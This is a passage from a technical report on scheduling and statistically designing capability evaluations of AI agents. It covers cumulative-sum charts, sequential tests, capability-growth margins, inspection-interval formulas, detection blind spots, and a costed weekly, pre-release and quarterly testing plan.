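Running the reference ten times on 100 tasks has a one-time cost of $2,100. More runs of the reference alone can't bring the smallest detectable change below 7.7 points, because the new version's single run still varies by chance. Running the new version ten times would cost $2,100 every month.

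Running the reference several times also keeps one unlucky score from distorting every later comparison. If the company runs the reference only once and it scores four points too low by chance, every later version will seem four points better than it is.

### Small suites and related tasks

These formulas assume that luck follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, error bars meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did so even less often.

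The usual formula doesn't work when an agent fails every task, because it gives a standard error of zero, as if the company were certain that the agent could never succeed. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. If the agent fails all 20 of the reserve tasks that no past version has solved, both methods give a range of roughly 0 to 16% for its success rate, so it might still solve nearly one in six tasks of that kind.

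A test of a given size is also less precise when its tasks are related. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. The score on 40 random tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 points when all 40 came from two projects, which made those 40 tasks about as precise as 26 random ones. The effect was much stronger for mathematics problems that share a template. The standard deviation for 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

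The precision of a paired comparison depends on whether an update changes scores on related tasks together, as the decompiler did for the security tasks. A company that wants to generalize beyond its own tasks should therefore count task families as well as tasks when it calculates its error bars.

### One success and eight in a row

An average success rate of 60% could come from an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks, or from one that has a 60% chance of solving each task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a result from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and solved 25% of tasks eight times in a row. If it had a 61% chance of solving each task, it would have solved only 2% of them eight times in a row. GPT-4o was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others.

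In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran newer models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. The table compares these models with two agents from the coding study by Bjarnason and colleagues.

| Agent | Success on one attempt | Success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, business tasks | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 attempts) |
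| Kimi K3, business tasks | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 attempts) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, business tasks | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 attempts) |
| Devstral 2, coding tasks | 63.5% | 49.1% (5 attempts) |
| DeepSWE-Preview, coding tasks | 34.4% | 15.5% (5 attempts) |

The best measure to watch depends on the kind of harm. Success on every attempt matters if the harm requires an agent to work unsupervised through many steps without a mistake. But someone using an agent to look for a security flaw can keep trying and needs only one success. Qwen3.8-27B looks much more capable by that standard, because it solved 89.4% of the business tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

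The same measures help explain a rise in the average. In the comparison by Milletarì and Kundu, the trained model was clearly better on single attempts. When they counted tasks solved at least once in five attempts, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 attempts it almost disappeared. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes solve. An increase in the number of tasks solved at least once would be better evidence of a new ability.

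### The cost of looking every week

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the company tests an unchanged agent every week and the luck is independent each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

Monthly testing gives 46%. Staff who investigate several false alarms a year may start to dismiss real ones.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the 52 tests, so that each has a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. This raises the threshold to 3.3 standard errors and, for 100 paired tasks, the minimum detectable change from 10.9 points to 16. Although the company would be testing more often, each test would be less sensitive to small changes, because this method evaluates each week's results without using those from earlier weeks.

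### Adding up small rises

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed a chart that accumulates evidence from one test to the next. Factories use these cumulative-sum charts to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. For a rise in an agent's score, the running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + d_t - k)$$

where *d* is the week's score minus the reference checkpoint's average, and *k* is an allowance that the company subtracts every week. The usual choice for *k* is half the rise that the company wants to catch. While the agent stays the same, the allowance pulls the total back towards zero. After a lasting rise, the total climbs until it reaches an alarm level.

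Suppose the company runs a 50-task suite every week for $105, and luck moves each week's score by about four points. The company wants to catch a four-point rise, so it sets the allowance at 2 and the alarm at 16, four times the weekly variation. An update in week 4 raises the agent's true success rate by four points.

| Week | Score minus reference | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
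| 1 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | +6 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | +6 | +4 | 4 |
| 7 | +4 | +2 | 6 |
| 8 | +6 | +4 | 10 |
| 9 | +2 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | +6 | +4 | 14 |
| 11 | +6 | +4 | 18 |

An ordinary test at the 5% level detects a rise only if it reaches about 7.8 points in one week, and no week's rise is close to that. The chart signals a change in week 11, at the eighth test of the changed agent.

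The chart takes about eight weeks on average to detect a rise of this size. With these settings, an unchanged agent would set off a false alarm roughly once in 330 weeks, or a little over six years. A rule that treated each week separately would need a threshold of about 11 points to match that rate, and would then take about 25 weeks on average to detect a four-point rise. The chart also detects big jumps quickly, since a single week at 18 points above the reference raises the total from zero to the alarm level.

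The chart depends on an accurate reference. If the reference's score is four points too low, the total will climb as it would after a real four-point rise. Running the reference 20 times on the 50 tasks would cost $2,100 and reduce its typical error to less than one point.

### Tests that stay valid however often anyone looks

A cumulative-sum chart makes false alarms rare, but it will give one if the company runs it for long enough. Some sequential tests keep the chance of ever giving a false alarm below 5%, even if the company checks after every result and stops whenever it likes.

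One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the new version is better. The company makes new runs of both versions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where one version succeeds and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each of these tasks is a fair coin toss. The gambler stakes half the money on each one, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The company can therefore report an improvement when the money reaches $20.

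The earlier result of 13 switches in the new version's favour and 4 against would turn $1 into 1.5<sup>13</sup> × 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about $12. With this result, a company that had planned a single test would report a change at the 5% level, but one that checks continually would need more evidence.

In the betting test, the gambler tends to lose money while the versions are equally good. If the agent improves after six quiet months, the gambler may have almost nothing left and need a long run of wins to recover. The cumulative-sum chart avoids this because its total never falls below zero, so it suits year-round monitoring. The betting test is better for judging a single update, since the company can stop paying for rollouts as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

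### An accurate estimate can still miss a jump

The fixed suite of 200 questions that She and Lin used had an average error of only 1.40 points when they compared its score with the full score from the same run. If the agent was lucky in that run, the luck raised both scores and was not counted as error. The small average error is therefore not enough to establish that the suite could detect a change of two or three points.

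The suite's average error of 1.40 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.75. Suppose random variation between runs adds another 1.5 points, the median in the coding study. The minimum detectable change is then roughly nine points if both errors are independent from one version to the next, and roughly six if the suite's error is the same for both versions and cancels out.

She and Lin left the study of missed changes to future work, but a company could use its past results to check how often its own small suite misses them. It would choose pairs of past versions whose full scores are known to differ by five or ten points, apply its alarm rule to their small-suite results, and count how often the alarm sounds. Pairs of runs from the same version would show how often the rule gives a false alarm.

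## How far apart the tests can be

If an agent's ability grows a little each week, a tester can predict how much it will gain between tests and allow a safety margin for that gain. The tester can't predict a sudden jump from a single update this way, so they have to test often enough to limit how long a jump could go unnoticed.

### Growth between results

Suppose a tester starts an evaluation every *T* days and needs *L* days to finish it. Each result describes the system as it was when the evaluation started, and the next result arrives *T* + *L* days after that. If the system's capability doubles every *d* days, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

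$$2^{(T+L)/d}$$

The best-known estimates of *d* come from time horizons. METR found that the horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 fitted an exponential curve, which doubles at regular intervals, much better than a straight line. In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

If tests are six months apart and each takes two weeks, *T* + *L* is 196.5 days, or 1.5 doublings, and capability grows 2.8-fold. An agent that could handle one-hour tasks when one test began could handle tasks of nearly three hours by the time the next result arrived.

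The answer depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Basis for the doubling time | Doubling time | Growth in six months and two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 2.0-fold |
| Models since 2023, older set of tasks | 165 days | 2.3-fold |
| Models since 2023, newer set of tasks | 131 days | 2.8-fold |
| Models since 2024, newer set of tasks | 89 days | 4.6-fold |
| Twice as fast as the 131-day trend | 66 days | 8-fold |

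The first four rows use METR's estimates. The drop from 165 days to 131 came mainly from a change in the tasks, including an increase in their number from 170 to 228, so part of the apparent growth rate depends on what the testers choose to measure.

The last row is a guess about the present, based on METR's estimate that benchmark scores at Anthropic have been rising about twice as fast as before. METR attributes most of that speed-up to help from AI models, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The growth of time horizons may not have sped up by the same amount. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also conclude from METR's tests of public models that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

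Growth rates also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. A tester assessing laboratory work may need to use a different doubling time. All these trends compare new models with old ones. An agent that keeps the same model might improve slowly for a year and then sharply when its developer replaces the model.

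### A margin for steady growth

A tester can allow for steady growth by setting an alert below the dangerous level. If an agent would need stronger safeguards at a horizon of eight hours, and capability can grow 2.8-fold before the next result, the alert should be set at eight hours divided by 2.8, or about 2 hours and 50 minutes.

The worst case is an agent that scores just under the alert, at 2 hours and 45 minutes. Its horizon is 7.2 hours when the next test begins six months later and 7.8 hours when the result arrives, which leaves the developer about five days before it reaches eight. If the safeguards take a month to install, the exponent has to include that month too, which raises the margin to 3.3-fold and lowers the alert to about 2 hours and 25 minutes.

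A wide margin has a cost. An agent that tests exactly at the alert gets its safeguards about six months before it needs them, and customers may lose useful features for that time. The developer can use a narrower margin *M* if it tests more often:

$$T = d \log_2 M - L$$

With a twofold margin and a two-week evaluation, the longest interval between tests is 117 days at a 131-day doubling time and about 52 days at a 66-day doubling time. Slow evaluations soon make such a schedule impossible. With an eight-week laboratory trial and a 66-day doubling time, the developer would have to start a new trial every ten days.

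The margin also has to cover measurement errors. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes a human. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between human workers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An agent measured at 2 hours and 45 minutes could then have a true horizon of 6.3 hours, which uses up most of the margin. This error cancels out if the developer set the eight-hour limit using the same tasks and human times, but not if the limit came from another source, such as the time an expert needs to break into a real network.

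Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 2.8-fold margin that starts at 5 minutes could disappear much faster than one that starts at 3 hours.

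A margin based on steady growth doesn't protect against a sudden jump. If an update quadruples an agent's horizon from 2.5 hours to 10 hours, the agent passes the alert and the eight-hour limit on the same day. A developer that tests every six months might learn of this six and a half months later.

It can be hard to tell whether such a jump has happened. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The 131-day trend would give a rise of about 40% in that time. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the jump may have been mostly noise.

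### The inspection formula

Engineers face a similar problem with equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. A standby generator that breaks in March may stay broken until somebody inspects it in June or the power goes out. In 1963, Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out how to schedule such inspections. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives a simple version that also works for capability jumps.

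Let *c* be the cost of one test, λ the average number of jumps a year, and *k* the cost of leaving one jump undetected for a year. Testing every *T* years costs *c*/*T* a year. If jumps happen at random times, each lasts half an interval on average before the next test, at a cost of *kT*/2. The total yearly cost is

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda k T}{2}$$

Longer intervals lower the first term and raise the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*k*/2, equals zero, which gives

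$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda k}}$$

Suppose a full evaluation costs the company with the monthly updates $40,000. Six attempts at each of the 500 tasks cost $6,300, experts charge $20,000 for 200 hours of grading, and the rest pays for staff to set up the tests and review the transcripts. If the agent has two jumps a year and an undetected jump costs $1 million a year, the best interval is √(80,000 / 2,000,000), or 0.2 years (73 days).

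| Interval | Tests, per year | Undetected jumps, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | $2,080,000 | $19,000 | $2,099,000 |
| One month | $480,000 | $83,000 | $563,000 |
| 73 days | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Three months | $160,000 | $250,000 | $410,000 |
| Six months | $80,000 | $500,000 | $580,000 |
| One year | $40,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,040,000 |

Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total cost by only 25%, and the company could round 73 days up to three months for an extra $10,000 a year. Each evaluation takes two weeks, which would add about $77,000 a year at any interval. A faster evaluation would therefore save money without changing the best interval.

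The square root means that an input has to change fourfold to double or halve the interval.

| Change from the example | Best interval |
|---|---|
| No change | 73 days |
| A test costs $4,000 | 23 days |
| A test costs $160,000 | 146 days |
| One jump every two years | 146 days |
| Eight jumps a year | 37 days |
| An undetected jump costs $100,000 a year | 231 days |
| An undetected jump costs $10 million a year | 23 days |
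| An undetected jump costs $100 million a year | 7 days |

The formula is an approximation that works best when jumps are rare compared with tests. The exact rule in *Inspection Policies* minimizes the cost up to the first detected failure, and it puts the company's tests 68 days apart.

Both versions assume jumps are equally likely at any time. If progress speeds up, the intervals should get shorter. In an example from *Inspection Policies* with a steadily rising failure rate, the best first interval is 206 time units, the second is 102 and the fourteenth is 47. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats the number of tests per year as a rate that can change continuously. When the loss is proportional to the delay, the best rate at time *t* is √(*kh*/2*c*), where *h* is the rate of jumps at that time. If jumps become twice as common, the company should test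 about 1.4 times as often.

Jumps that arrive with an update don't happen at random times, and the company can check for them before the release. It therefore needs scheduled tests only for the jumps those checks miss. If the checks catch one of the two jumps a year, λ falls to 1 and the best interval rises to 103 days.

### Pricing a catastrophe

The main objection to using this formula for AI is that nobody knows *k* when the harm could be catastrophic. A developer could estimate *k* by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability over a year. For a harm of $10 billion, a probability of one in 10,000 gives a *k* of $1 million and a best interval of 73 days, while a probability of one in 100 gives a *k* of $100 million and a best interval of about a week. Too few disasters of this kind have happened to show which probability is closer to the truth.

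Because of the square root, a hundredfold error in *k* causes only a tenfold error in the interval, but that is still too large for the company to decide whether to test every week or every quarter. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a schedule that limits the worst possible cost when the probability of failure is unknown, but the tester still has to supply the cost of an undetected failure.

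A developer is also likely to estimate *k* too low, because most of the harm from a stolen cyberweapon or a released pathogen would fall on others, while the developer can lose at most its own value. Minimizing the average cost treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a small loss that is certain, which many people would reject when the loss is measured in lives.

The formula is still useful in reverse. For a developer that has already chosen an interval, the implied cost of an undetected jump is

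$$k = \frac{2c}{\lambda T^2}$$

With two jumps a year and $40,000 tests, a six-month interval makes sense only if an undetected jump costs about $160,000 a year. That is a low figure for, say, an agent that can break into company networks. A developer that thinks the figure is far too low should test more often, even if it can't estimate the true cost.

The company can also avoid the problem by choosing the longest acceptable delay and working backwards. If it decides that a dangerous ability must never go unnoticed for more than 105 days, and an evaluation takes 14 days, it has to start one at least every 91 days. Choosing 105 days still involves a judgment about harm, but other people can understand and criticize that judgment more easily than an estimate of *k*. This schedule assumes that the evaluation will detect the ability the first time.

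### Tests that miss some jumps

Real tests miss some jumps. Suppose each test has a chance *p* of detecting a jump, and that a miss in one test doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The first test comes half an interval after the jump on average. It takes 1/*p* tests on average to detect the jump, so there are 1/*p* − 1 further intervals to wait. The expected delay, leaving out the time to run the test, is

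$$\frac{T}{2} + T\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right) = T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A weekly test that catches only 30% of jumps has an expected delay of 1 × (3.33 − 0.5), or 2.8 weeks. A test that catches 95% but runs every 26 weeks has an expected delay of 26 × (1.05 − 0.5), or about 14 weeks. The weekly test detects jumps sooner on average because it runs so much more often. After ten weekly tests, the chance that a jump is still undetected is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 3%.

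The same delay can go into the cost formula, which gives a best interval of

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda k\,(1/p - 1/2)}}$$

If the company's $40,000 evaluation caught only half of the jumps, the best interval would fall from 73 days to 42. There are more exact methods for other kinds of equipment. Kaio and Osaki (1988) derived the best schedule for inspections with two kinds of error, and *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for inspections that are unreliable and also take time. AI evaluations can have both of these problems, unreliability and delay.

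### When the cheap test is blind

The weekly test's advantage depends on each run being an independent chance to detect a jump in capability. That assumption is reasonable if the test misses jumps because of random variation in the rollouts. But if it misses a jump because none of its tasks use the new ability, running it again won't help.

Suppose the weekly test catches 30% of jumps because it can detect only three in ten kinds of jump. It detects those at the first attempt, after half a week on average. It never detects the other 70%, whereas it would detect almost all jumps within a year if its misses were independent. When it misses the same kinds of jump every week, the half-yearly evaluation is much better, despite its average delay of 14 weeks.

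Most suites fall somewhere between these extremes. Let *b* be the share of jumps that the weekly test can never see, and assume that it has a 30% chance each week of catching any of the others. If the agent stays in use for a year after a jump, the weekly test's average delay is about

$$2.8\,(1-b) + 52\,b \text{ weeks}$$

This exceeds the half-yearly evaluation's 14 weeks once *b* reaches about 24%. So a weekly test can be worse on average even when it detects three-quarters of all jumps. If the agent stays in use for longer, a smaller blind spot is enough to make the weekly test worse.

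The company can estimate its blind spot with the same pairs of past versions it uses to count missed changes. Suppose it runs the weekly test several times on ten pairs, each containing a known jump in ability, and every run catches three of the jumps. If the three differ from run to run, the misses are mostly luck and frequent testing will make up for them, but if they are always the same three, the company needs different tasks rather than more tests. This method can only reveal blind spots for kinds of ability that earlier full evaluations could detect.

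### Missing tests above the threshold

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled blind spots that appear as systems become more dangerous. Their model makes four main assumptions:

1. Testers can put all their tests in order on a single scale of danger.
2. At each level *u* on that scale, the tests have a sensitivity *r*(*u*), the rate at which they detect a system that can reach that level.
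3. The testers' estimate of the danger is the highest level at which any test gives a positive result.
4. Tests for dangers beyond the system's true level always give a negative result, so there are no false alarms.

If a system's true level is *y* and the threshold is *y*\*, the chance that the tests miss the crossing is

$$P(\text{miss}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y} r(u)\,du\right)$$

We can derive the exponential by dividing the range between the threshold and the system's true level into thin slices. Each slice has a small chance of giving a positive result, equal to its sensitivity times its width. The testers miss the crossing only if every slice gives a negative result, so the chance of a miss is the product of the slices' chances of a negative result.

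Bova and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. With a constant sensitivity of 0.5, the tests miss a system at level 10 with probability e<sup>−2.5</sup>, or 0.08. In their next example, the evaluators lack the resources to build harder tests, so the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The exponent becomes −(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4), or −0.9, and the chance of missing the system rises to 0.4, even though the tests below the threshold are as good as before.

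Higher sensitivity just above the threshold makes a miss less likely. With a sensitivity of 2 up to level 6, the tests miss the crossing only 9% of the time, even with the same weak tests at higher levels. This advantage disappears if the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range. For a threshold at 8, the chance of a miss is 82% in both cases.

The model also shows how a record of past delays can mislead. Bova and colleagues measured the average delay among crossings that the tests eventually detected, assuming that danger rises by one level per unit of time. When the harder tests disappeared, this average fell from 1.5 to 1.27 units, although testing had become much worse, because the slow detections had turned into misses. A company that looked only at the jumps it had found could wrongly conclude that its testing had improved.

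If testers put all their effort into tests above the threshold, they would see no sign of rising danger until a system had already crossed it, and would have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They also find that starting late is expensive, because testers must build the same tests in less time and know less about where the frontier is.

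The numbers in these examples are illustrations. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to work out the sensitivity of real evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The model also leaves out false alarms, the cost of testing and dangers that come from a combination of abilities. A single scale can't describe an agent that is excellent at finding security flaws and poor at using them.

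Repeated testing has little value in their simulations because an unchanged test gives the same result each time for an ability the system already had. Only new abilities or new tests add information. The weekly test's 2.8-week delay is based on the opposite assumption. Their model is therefore more useful for deciding which tests to build than how often to run them.

### A plan for the company

The company can combine frequent cheap tests, checks before each update and a maximum interval between full evaluations.

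Every week, the company runs 124 tasks on a copy of the live agent with its current notes. These are the 50-task suite, the 20 reserve tasks that no past version has solved, and all 54 tasks in the three families that worry the company most. A program grades them, and each round costs $260.

The company tracks the suite's score on a cumulative-sum chart and looks at each family separately. In the family of 18 security tasks, for example, it can set the alarm at five successes. An agent with a 5% chance at each task would set off that alarm about once in 600 weeks, while the agent with the decompiler would have a 99.9% chance of setting it off in its first week. The rule for the reserve tasks, two or more successes out of 20, would give a false alarm about once a year. After an alarm, the company can repeat those tasks for $42 and pay for a full evaluation only if the alarm sounds again.

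Before releasing each monthly update, the company runs the new version once on all 500 tasks. Experts also check 50 of the outputs, which brings the cost to $6,050. If the results look suspicious, the company holds back the update until it has finished a full evaluation.

A full evaluation also starts every 91 days, even if no alarm has sounded. The agent has been gaining 1.5 points a month, so it could gain about five points between the start of one evaluation and the result of the next. Since the company needs stronger safeguards at 60%, it should start preparing them when the agent scores about 55% on a full evaluation.

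| Part of the plan | Rounds per year | Cost per round | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly tests | 52 | $260 | $13,500 |
| Checks before updates | 12 | $6,050 | $72,600 |
| Scheduled full evaluations | 4 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Full evaluations after alarms | 3 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | | | $366,100 |

The three evaluations after alarms allow for two real jumps and one false alarm. A full evaluation of every update would cost $480,000 a year and would not cover notes the agent wrote after the release.

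The longest delay depends on which tests can see the jump.

| Tests that detect the jump | Longest time in use before the result |
|---|---|
| The check before an update | None |
| A full evaluation, at the first attempt | 105 days |
| A full evaluation, at the second attempt | 196 days |
| None | No limit |

The weekly tests shorten the average delay, but they can't guarantee a shorter maximum. Suppose they can detect 60% of the jumps in the live agent, with a 30% chance of detecting each of those in any given week, and that full evaluations detect 95%. With two weeks added for the full evaluation, the average delay is about 4.8 weeks for jumps that the weekly tests can detect and 9.2 weeks for the rest, or 6.6 weeks overall. The company could reduce the harm further by restricting the agent's tools as soon as an alarm sounds.

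Whether the plan is worth its price depends again on *k*, the yearly cost of an undetected jump. Suppose one of the two yearly jumps arrives in an update and the company catches it before release. If *k* is $1 million, the other jump costs $126,000 on average before it is detected, and the plan's total is about $492,000. Quarterly full evaluations alone would cost $160,000, plus $353,000 for undetected jumps, or $513,000 in all, so the plan saves only about $21,000. If *k* is $10 million, the plan costs $1.6 million, compared with $3.7 million for quarterly evaluations alone.

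The weekly tests are affordable because each rollout costs $2.10. If the 124 tasks were three-hour tasks run at GPT-6 Astra's prices, they would cost about $49,000 a week, or $2.6 million a year. The company would then have to choose a single ability to watch closely. Running only the 18 security tasks once a month would cost about $86,000 a year. A jump in any other ability could then go unnoticed until the next check of an update or the next full evaluation.
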